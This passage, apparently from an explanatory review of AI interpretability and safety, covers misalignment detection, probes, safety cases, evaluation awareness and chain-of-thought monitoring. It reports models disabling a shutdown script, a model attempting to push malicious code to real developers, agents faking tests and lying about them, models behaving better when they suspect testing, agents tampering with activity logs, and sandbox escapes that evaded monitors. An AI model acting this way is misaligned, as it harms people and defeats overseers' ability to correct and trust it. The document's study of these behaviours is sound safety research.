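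The OpenAI team compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, a comparison developers can also make when they review a model for release. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity had increased, tried steering the model with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest represented a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was incorrect, sometimes before misalignment appeared in the model's sampled answers.

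A model's activations before fine-tuning can help predict which questions will prompt misaligned answers afterward. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the activations of models with 32 billion weights as they read test questions, then fine-tuned the models on harmful data. The earlier activations accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation between questions in how badly the models later behaved. However, these activations cannot show whether a new dataset will cause misalignment, because they are the same whatever the dataset.

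That requires examining the data, whose dangers may not be obvious. Zhang and colleagues found that training on even the highest-rated answers from a chemistry forum caused some misalignment. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an AI system read each dataset and rate how strongly and broadly it encouraged bad behaviour. A simple statistical forecaster then combined these ratings with the existing tendencies of the model being trained and the frequency of each kind of failure in earlier training runs. In tests on datasets and stronger models it had not seen before, the forecaster was given one case in which a failure emerged and one in which it did not, and it gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. Leading AI models asked for a forecast directly scored between 48% and 65%, where chance is 50%.

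Chen and colleagues measured misalignment with multiple-choice questions. Removing the examples their method flagged often improved a model's answers to those questions, but it was unclear whether this also helped in open-ended conversation. Their success also illustrates the warning from Biderman and colleagues, because a forecast made by reading the data can be accurate without explaining how the network changes.

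Stopping training sooner can prevent a model from acquiring a bad trait. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. Models usually mastered the task before becoming misaligned, so in most cases stopping early avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the task performance. Barez and colleagues describe a method that steers a model during fine-tuning to limit how much of an unwanted trait it acquires. They also describe how filtering dangerous biological material out of the original training data kept models with 6.9 billion weights from learning it.

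But early prevention may not last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed the text about AI in models' initial training data, which made some of the models better behaved. They still became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

### Knowing that something changed

A serious objection to monitoring training is that a signal may show that a model changed without showing how. A rise in the learning coefficient could mean that the model has learned grammar or acquired a dangerous skill. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to interpret each change, and they expect only large ones to stand out. Barez and colleagues add that nearly all the evidence is retrospective. Researchers usually know what a model has learned before they search its checkpoints for an early sign, and nobody has used the coefficient to predict such a change.

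Supporters can reply that researchers can use the signal to decide when and where to look, then identify the change with other methods. The toxic persona feature corresponds to a recognisable trait, and steering confirms that it affects behaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for the attention heads most involved in misalignment in models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful advice. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every model, and activations from one model could partly replace those in another. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) connects the change to its source in the data. Examples whose features lie close to toxic ones are especially likely to cause misalignment.

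This answer works well for traits that researchers already know to look for. The OpenAI team found the toxic persona feature by studying models that were visibly misaligned. Developers would have no such feature to watch for a hidden aim that nobody has thought of. A general measure such as the learning coefficient would be most useful in that case but would give the least information about the cause. Still, a developer who sees an unexplained change can pause training, return to an earlier checkpoint and investigate. Barez and colleagues outline such a procedure, with acceptable limits set in advance and new tests after every intervention, but no published system carries out all of it at scale.

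The approach also requires access to the training process, because a customer or regulator who receives only the finished weights cannot see how they formed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* therefore recommends that companies selling fine-tuning as a service give customers access to intermediate checkpoints and tools for monitoring alignment.

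## The case for understanding only as much as a task needs

A company that wants to know when users ask its chatbot for help with a crime needs a reliable way to recognise such requests. It may not need a full account of how the chatbot works, or of how training produced it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda and the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind argue more generally that partial understanding is valuable when it lets researchers do a specific, important job, and that researchers should choose the simplest method that does it.

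### Why the team changed course

Nanda led the work on the small network that adds numbers on a circle. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said this result had made it seem possible to understand everything important in a model. Nanda used to see a low chance that interpretability would be enormously important, but now sees a high chance that it will be moderately important, and no longer expects it to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive.

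The team still thinks that research on the inside of models has gone well. Researchers have found, for example, that models contain a representation of whether they have stored any facts about a person or place. But such findings came from very incomplete accounts of the models. In the team's interpretation, a network has some legible structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also help it perform. Researchers have made little progress on the tail. Larger sparse autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones left in the reconstruction error, but the error shows no sign of going away. Current models also reason at length and use tools over many steps, which most existing techniques handle badly.

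Some models now recognise tests or exploit flaws in their training, so researchers who worry about such behaviour can study it directly instead of working on toy problems. The team also takes seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is two to five years away, and it particularly values work that would be useful within that time.

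Its method starts from a goal that matters for future systems, such as being able to tell when a model is lying. Researchers can't test a method on systems that don't exist yet, so they pick a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. The proxy is a good one if success on it would make the researchers more confident that they were getting closer to the goal.

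### Casper's engineering standard

The team credits Stephen Casper and others with making these points earlier. In *EIS II*, part of a series on interpretability for engineers, Casper tells a parable based on a 2015 failure in which Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas. Alice, a skilled interpretability researcher, traces the neurons involved and supports her explanation with five types of evidence. But when a colleague edits the model based on her explanation, it begins to label gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data and notices that it contains very few Black people. Retraining on more representative data mostly fixes the problem.

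Casper concludes that engineers should judge interpretability by the same standard as other methods. By that standard, a test score, a fact about the dataset or a circuit is worth little unless it helps someone build or use a model better. One reader pointed out that Google's actual remedy, at least until 2018, was to stop the software from labelling anything as a gorilla. That would have passed any test for the original error, but it also left the software unable to label real gorillas. Casper's standard therefore depends heavily on which results the engineer decides to measure.

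### Sparse autoencoders against a plain probe

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how closely an autoencoder could reproduce a model's activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much the remaining error would affect anything they wanted to do.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported a more practical test. The task was to recognise when a user wanted help with something harmful, even if the prompt contained a jailbreak (wording meant to get past a model's refusals). They compared two kinds of probe on Gemma 2 9B. One was an ordinary linear probe, which multiplies every number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The other could use only one or a few of the autoencoder's features.

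The researchers expected a probe limited to a few meaningful features, such as ones for danger or violence, to do better on unfamiliar prompts than a probe with access to everything. A probe with full access can learn accidental patterns in its training data, whereas the meaningful features ought to carry over to new cases.

The training set had 4,046 prompts. Harmful requests came from one public collection and harmless ones from another, and the researchers added four jailbreaks to harmful requests. They also put harmful text into harmless tasks, such as counting its words, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting alarming words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, including repeating the text in capitals.

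The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single autoencoder feature separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well, even in the training set. Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

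Part of the reason was that the autoencoder had lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations instead of the originals, AUROC fell by only about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones.

The share of harmful requests the probe catches depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept, so the figure of 0.999 does not mean that it catches 99.9% of them. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people would probably be "a lot more impressed than they should be". The probe detects harmful requests from users, not harmful intentions in the model. Attackers have also had little opportunity to try to defeat such probes.

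The autoencoder did help expose a flaw in the data. One of its best features for separating the two sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this flaw before the final comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the discovery. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, could find such flaws about as well with simpler methods. They also tested probes on many other datasets, and their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports no consistent advantage for autoencoders even in difficult conditions.

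These results fit a distinction Nanda (2025) drew in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Sparse autoencoders are useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for and need ideas, but probes and steering work better when researchers already know the concept they want to detect or change. The team therefore made autoencoders a lower priority but did not abandon them.

### AxBench

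Detecting a concept is one use of interpretability, and controlling it is another. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for both on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. To test steering, they gave a model ordinary instructions and tried to make it bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

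score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A method therefore gets no credit for making a model write about bridges if the text is incoherent.

One of the simplest methods, difference in means, averages the activations from texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average from texts that don't, and uses the result as a direction. LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, trains a small set of additional weights. The average results for these and some other methods were:

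| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

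Asking the model to mention the concept worked far better than adding a direction to its activations. The autoencoders scored poorly on detection largely because of their feature labels. Their score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers used examples to pick the feature. The detection task also seems to have been easy, since a classifier that used word counts instead of the model's activations scored 0.914. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering, so a method that does well on one proxy task can do badly on another, even with the same concepts and models.

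*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly reverses the result on steering. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the autoencoders had steered poorly because their features were badly labelled. The published labels were descriptions of each feature written by language models. They instead matched features to the tags that users had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. For several of the forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features worked about as well as the LoRA result in *AxBench*, though still not as well as prompting.

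The two studies measured somewhat different things. Wu, Arora and colleagues sampled concepts from a published list, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected features that already matched a tag well, so their result shows what an autoencoder's best features can do, not what a typical feature does. They don't recommend steering for products either, and call it "controlled damage" to the model. They see more value in using it to check labels, since the label "baseball" is probably right if strengthening that feature makes the model write about baseball.

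### One task from start to finish

Nanda's team recommends trying prompting, reading the chain of thought, steering and probing before anything more elaborate. Simple methods are quicker to try and leave less room for mistakes. They can also be the best available, as when Anthropic suppressed a model's evaluation awareness by steering with a direction taken from a single pair of prompts.

The team followed its own advice when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist shutdown. The model was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. To find out whether the model was trying to preserve itself, the researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they stated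 in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They never needed to examine its activations. But the explanation may not apply to other models, because in later work some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

Detecting lies is a harder task, and simple methods may not be enough for it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests catching lies that today's models tell in ordinary use, as a stand-in for detecting deception in future systems. For example, a coding agent might fake tests and then lie when a user asks about them.

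The researchers collect sessions in which an agent said that its code had passed its tests. They check each report against the computer's log of what the agent ran. A false report could be an honest mistake, so they count it as a lie only if there is further evidence, such as code the agent wrote to fake the result. If they can't find enough clear cases, they advise waiting until better ones appear. They also set aside a different kind of lie for later, perhaps claims that the agent read a document it never opened.

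Then they try the simple methods. They ask a second model to read each session and judge whether the report was honest. They search the agent's chain of thought for signs of a plan to deceive. They also train a linear probe on the agent's activations as it writes its report, which adds almost no compute to running the agent.

Suppose one report in 100 is a lie, and the probe catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of the honest reports. Out of 10,000 reports, it would flag 90 of the 100 lies and 99 of the 9,900 honest reports. Just over half the flagged reports would be honest, but if the company can have someone review 189 sessions, this may be good enough. The project could then stop, although nobody would know how the model decides to lie. The team's rules do not settle how many missed lies are acceptable. That depends on what the agent has permission to do.

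A more complex tool would be worth trying if the simple methods failed in a way that mattered. For example, the probe might still detect 90% of lies about tests but only 40% of lies about documents. The researchers would first look for the reason, and a sparse autoencoder might show that the probe was detecting something about test code instead of dishonesty. They could then design a better method. To be worth the extra work, it would have to beat the simple ones on a third kind of lie that nobody had used to develop it.

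Even then, the team warns, a detector that responds only to open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a set of clumsy lies but miss a model that deceives strategically.

### When the score takes over

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the team's position, says its main risk is that a score may become a worse measure of the real goal the harder researchers work to improve it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that pursuing the score will crowd out understanding altogether. Researchers who work with activations have extra work to do, yet they must compete with people who only rewrite a prompt. The essay predicts that the projects with the best scores will survive, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works. Its main example is a tool in which one language model describes another's activations in words, sometimes including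 things that the activations don't contain. Such a tool might be useful for monitoring even though its descriptions could be false.

The test on harmful requests gives this criticism some support. Smith and colleagues learned that the linear probe outperformed the autoencoder, but not why. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder might have failed to learn the right ones. Its features might also represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones. The researchers were unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should have outperformed the probe. The result, along with similar ones from other groups, led the team to change its priorities before anyone had explained it.

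The team replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and ask colleagues to find it. Or they can use an explanation to predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop some behaviour, then test that change. This is a good answer for any single explanation, because a wrong one is likely to make wrong predictions. It is a weaker answer for coverage, the share of a model's behaviour that an explanation accounts for. Explanations could pass every such test and still leave most of the model's behaviour unexplained.

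Methods chosen because they work on present models may also fail on later ones. One of the best current ways to extract a model's secrets is to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let it continue. A commenter on the team's post expected this to stop working once models were capable enough to recognise the trick, and suggested training a current model to know about it and comparing methods on that model. The team accepts specially trained models for narrow questions like this, but prefers to study behaviour that arises on its own, because specially trained models may have quirks that won't generalise. It also expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to today's language models, and says that if they aren't, almost all experimental safety research has the same problem.

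That is true, but it doesn't answer Gao's point that people who don't know why a technique works can't tell when it will stop working. For example, the linear probe for harmful requests handled two new jailbreaks almost perfectly, but nobody can say from that result alone what sort of jailbreak would defeat it.

Other critics worry about what researchers will no longer attempt. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked readers to imagine that Newton or Darwin had to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and could consider only plans that would work within ten years. David Bau, who also studies the inside of neural networks, argued for curiosity-driven research in his reply to Nanda, *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). A reader of Casper's series similarly argued that electric cars were at first worse than petrol cars in almost every way and might not have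 survived a strict comparison.

The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. They think the field already has more than enough researchers doing this, because it is enjoyable work. Their compromise is to explore freely for about two weeks, then look for an objective task that would confirm what they found. They acknowledge that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic has been unusually successful with fewer restrictions, using such tasks mainly as a final check. They attribute that success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is plenty left to discover.

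Nanda's team and Gao agree on more than their stated goals suggest. Both think existing methods fall far short of a complete explanation, and both want explanations to face tests they could fail. Nanda's team calls complete reverse engineering one bet among several and would welcome a complex method that came out of it, provided the method worked on an important task. The smaller goal that Gao and colleagues suggest covers only a narrow range of inputs, so it is also a form of partial understanding.

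They disagree about what should count as progress until then. Gao counts a full explanation of a tiny network as progress, even if nobody would ever deploy that network, because the explanation may reveal patterns that recur in larger ones. Nanda's team thinks such networks are too different from frontier models to be a good place to explore, and wants to see a benefit on a model that people use.

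## The case for relying on tests and safeguards instead

Without examining any activations, Nanda's team worked out why Gemini 2.5 Pro was disabling a shutdown script. Some people would approach deployment in general the same way. They would test a model as hard as they can, monitor it in use, limit the harm it could do, and release it even if nobody could explain how it works.

### Trust without an explanation

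People already depend on many things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Drug regulators don't require a known mechanism to approve a medicine. They approve it because it worked and did little harm in trials, then watch for side effects that the trials missed. Patients judge surgeons by their training and results, even though nobody has traced a surgeon's decision through the neurons that produced it.

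Asking people to explain their decisions helps less than it seems to. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott, gives the example of a driver who picks one parking space over the next and would struggle to say why. If people cannot fully explain their own choices, it may be too much to ask for a full explanation of a large network's choices.

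Tests also have the better record in AI safety so far. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, cites the case of OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for it. Potts is an interpretability researcher but, if a livelihood were at stake, would rely for now on large, diverse teams of people and AI systems trying to expose a model's weaknesses.

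The comparison with medicine has limits. A drug's chemistry is the same in a trial as outside it, and is still the same ten years after approval. Developers replace their models every few months, which means much of the track record comes from earlier versions. Surgeons are a closer match because, like models, they can behave differently when someone is watching, but hospitals have long experience of how surgeons go wrong.

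### Explanations that leave out the exceptions

Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that a usable explanation of a large model exists. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour one neuron at a time. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so it would have to compress the weights by more than a billion to one. If that were possible, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A summary would also have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

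People who favor relying on tests and safeguards point to past explanations that later tests cast doubt on. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer, but some of these maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern until researchers tried a different set of sentences.

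This is a strong argument against a complete explanation that a person could read, but a weaker one against a partial explanation, since a meteorologist can explain a storm without mentioning molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott also want researchers to study and adjust patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing circuits, for example to make a model more honest, so they don't recommend relying on tests alone. Their point about unusual cases applies to testing too, because any set of tests leaves out most of those cases.

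### From test results to a safety case

Deciding whether to release a model requires an argument from its test results, and a safety case sets out that argument so that others can check it. Six British industries already use safety cases. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to AI. A developer would state where and for how long a system will operate and which outcomes are unacceptable, then argue that the probability of a catastrophe is below some threshold, such as 0.1%.

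Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant, is in jail, or doesn't steal. The matching arguments for an AI system are inability (it could not do the harm in any realistic setting), control (safeguards would stop it) and trustworthiness (it could do the harm but won't). For systems too complex for people to assess, they add deference, which means accepting the judgement of an AI adviser that has already earned trust.

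To argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, a red team (a group that tries to make the system fail) first lists the ways it might cause one. The team then designs safe tasks that the model would have to master before it could do any of them. In case the model is concealing an ability, the developer fine-tunes it on human demonstrations of those tasks and checks that it still falls well short. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that existing systems seemed "utterly incapable" of unacceptable outcomes, but they expected this argument to fail as models improved. The argument has become much harder to make for cyberattacks. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by real people who had no part in the test.

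Control arguments can still work for such a model. Suppose a power company wants an AI agent to propose changes to its software, and the outcome to avoid is a harmful change reaching the live system. A very short safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent rarely proposes a harmful change | It proposed none in 3,000 independent, realistic test tasks, so the rate is at most about 1 in 1,000 |
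| Reviewers would stop a harmful change | They caught all 60 that a red team planted, so they miss at most about 1 in 20 |
| The agent cannot alter the live system any other way | An outside security firm inspected its permissions and failed to get round them |
| The evidence stays current | The company repeats the tests after every update, and the approval expires after a year |

The figures in the first two rows come from the rule of three. Multiplied together, they allow about one harmful change in 20,000 proposals to get through. At 20 proposals a day, that is one every 1,000 days.

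But this multiplication is valid only if harmful changes are accidents similar to the ones the red team planted. An agent that intended harm could behave well in all 3,000 tests, which would make the first row worthless. A control argument therefore leaves out that row and assumes that the agent will use its best strategy. The agent's first attempt would then have at most a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding, unless it can disguise harmful code better than the red team could. The company can prevent a second attempt by withdrawing the agent as soon as reviewers catch it.

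In practice, developers combine several types of safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely, which the report supports partly with Anthropic's experience of earlier models. A third is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

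The people who write a safety case want it to succeed, and they may leave out a danger without anyone noticing. Charles Haddon-Cave raised this problem after investigating the crash of a British military Nimrod aircraft, and proposed "risk cases" that focus on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues suggest having outside experts write a risk case against each AI system, so that regulators hear both sides, as in a trial. They also want auditors to keep checking after release and to revoke approval if the evidence no longer supports it.

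### When a clean record proves nothing

A model that hides a trait during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) concludes that tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden aim, however well people run them. The paper accepts tests as sufficient for other claims, such as that a model has a certain ability or that its bias stays within some limit.

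How much a clean record is worth depends on how often a model with a hidden aim would give itself away. Suppose there is a 1% chance, before any tests, that a model has such an aim. If it would show the aim in 10% of tests, it has only a 0.9⁵⁰ chance, or about 0.5%, of getting through 50 independent tests. A model without the aim always passes. After 50 clean tests, the probability of a hidden aim is

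(0.01 × 0.9⁵⁰) / (0.01 × 0.9⁵⁰ + 0.99) ≈ 1/19,000.

If the model would show its aim in only one test in 1,000, the same record lowers the probability from 1% to 0.95%. If it recognises every test and behaves well, the probability stays at 1% no matter how many tests it passes.

Seth and Sankarapu don't think interpretability is mature enough to fill this gap on its own. The objection also doesn't refute the whole case for safeguards, because a control argument doesn't assume that the model has good aims. But it does assume that the developer knows what the model can do, and a model might also hide its abilities. Fine-tuning usually brings out hidden abilities, but Clymer and colleagues say nobody has a good understanding of when it fails.

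### How models behave when they suspect a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) describes the institute's findings from testing models before release. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one alignment test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

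*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

The 96% figure doesn't measure how often Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in tests. A model might consider that it is being tested, dismiss the idea and carry on, or it might wonder about tests just as often in real use. Anthropic's own figure is closer to what a deployer needs. Using interpretability tools, its investigators found strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of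 evaluation awareness*.

A small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when one added line identified the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one rather obvious trap, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

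OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a different result. It compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent met a warning or restriction and had to decide how to respond. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance, but telling it what the test was meant to measure had a substantial effect, which went in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

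Evaluation awareness can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. But the incident at UK AISI is a good reason not to excuse bad behaviour because the model thought that nothing was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it believes it is in a simulation.

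Newer models behaved better in this investigation, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This is a practical example of the hidden-trait problem, since either cause would produce the same improved results.

### Reading the chain of thought

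One middle course is to read what a model writes while it reasons. A monitor, usually another AI model, checks the text for signs that the model intends to misbehave, so nobody has to interpret any activations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety.

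The text may not match the computation, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out a cosine calculation that it had not performed. But a monitor doesn't need a faithful account of every step. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that on a difficult enough task, a model has to write down intermediate steps because it cannot do all the work internally. A harmful plan that takes a lot of reasoning should then leave traces in the text. This could change if developers rewarded models in ways that altered how they write, or built models that reason in activations instead of words.

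A safety case based on such monitoring would have to establish two main claims: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing down its reasoning, and that the monitor would notice such reasoning if the model wrote it down. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concluded that neither claim was ready to support a robust case, and called for tests of what models can do without a chain of thought.

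UK AISI has since run tests of this kind with mathematics problems. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that the institute estimates would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model it tested had solved only problems that would take about six minutes. This result makes the first claim harder to defend, although solving a mathematics problem is different from planning a catastrophe. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this without instructions.

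Developers have seen the same decline. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as less monitorable than earlier versions, and that OpenAI found a marked drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity. But their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR, an independent evaluation group, found no evidence that any agent had managed to alter its reasoning.

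If a monitor cannot rely on a model's reasoning, it can use only the model's actions. UK AISI tested this by asking models to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of the total for Mythos 5.2. The version tested also had its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

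Developers might be able to deliberately reverse a decline in monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The chain of thought can omit the relevant information or include it in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor can misjudge a clear chain of thought. Omission is the most serious problem because a better monitor cannot fix it. Training models specifically to be monitorable improved results in several settings, including for models whose monitorability had already declined. It is not yet clear whether the improvement would hold up after further training, or in a model that was trying to evade the monitor.

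### More realism, slower release and tighter limits

Supporters of testing can answer the hidden-trait objection by making tests more like real use, so that a model is less able to recognise them. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its safety tests and real use for this reason. In the calculation above, the same 50 tests were far more informative when a model gave itself away in one test in ten rather than one in 1,000. But more realism can't solve the whole problem, because a model like Mythos 5 may mistake real people for simulated ones. It would be better if a model behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test, which Anthropic asks of Claude in its published principles. Testers can check for this consistency by varying only what the model believes about being tested, as in the experiment with Fable 5.2.

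In a staged release, a developer gives the model to a few users, watches what happens, and expands access if nothing goes wrong, so real use provides further evidence. By the rule of three, 10,000 uses without a failure are still consistent with about 30 failures in a next stage of 100,000 uses, so each failure has to be small enough to tolerate. Staged release works well for ordinary faults. It is less useful against a model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave, because that opportunity may come only when the release is large or the model's permissions are broad.

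Limits on what a system can do don't depend on its aims. After the July incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them, before resuming most of its work around the start of October. Safeguards against misuse have also improved. A British government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the institute's testers needed minutes to find a general way past the safety rules of one generation of models, and several hours for a later generation. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

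Limits also make a system less useful. UK AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and a company's coding agent cannot fix software it isn't allowed to change. The more a deployer lets a system do, the more the argument for its safety has to depend on its good behaviour, which is the hardest thing to establish by testing. Potts expects adversarial tests to start failing as the stakes rise, and would fund long-term interpretability research now so that there is an alternative when they do.

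## How to tell whether an explanation of a network is correct

Interpretability can take over where tests fail only if people can tell a correct explanation from one that merely sounds right. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it added 36 and 59, it described steps that lead to the right sum but aren't the ones it used. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards, and Haiku's explanation meets only the first. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's.

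People disagree about deployment partly because they need explanations to meet different standards. An explanation that predicts a model's outputs may be enough to catch harmful requests. To rule out a hidden aim, the explanation must also describe the model's internal steps correctly, because a model with such an aim can give the same outputs as an honest one throughout testing.

### Five things to measure

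Barez and colleagues complain that researchers judge similar tools by incompatible measures. They grade sparse autoencoders by how well they reproduce activations and circuits by how much behaviour they recover, even though people use both to steer models. Papers also tend to report hand-picked examples and leave out the failures. The survey proposes grading every explanation on five dimensions:

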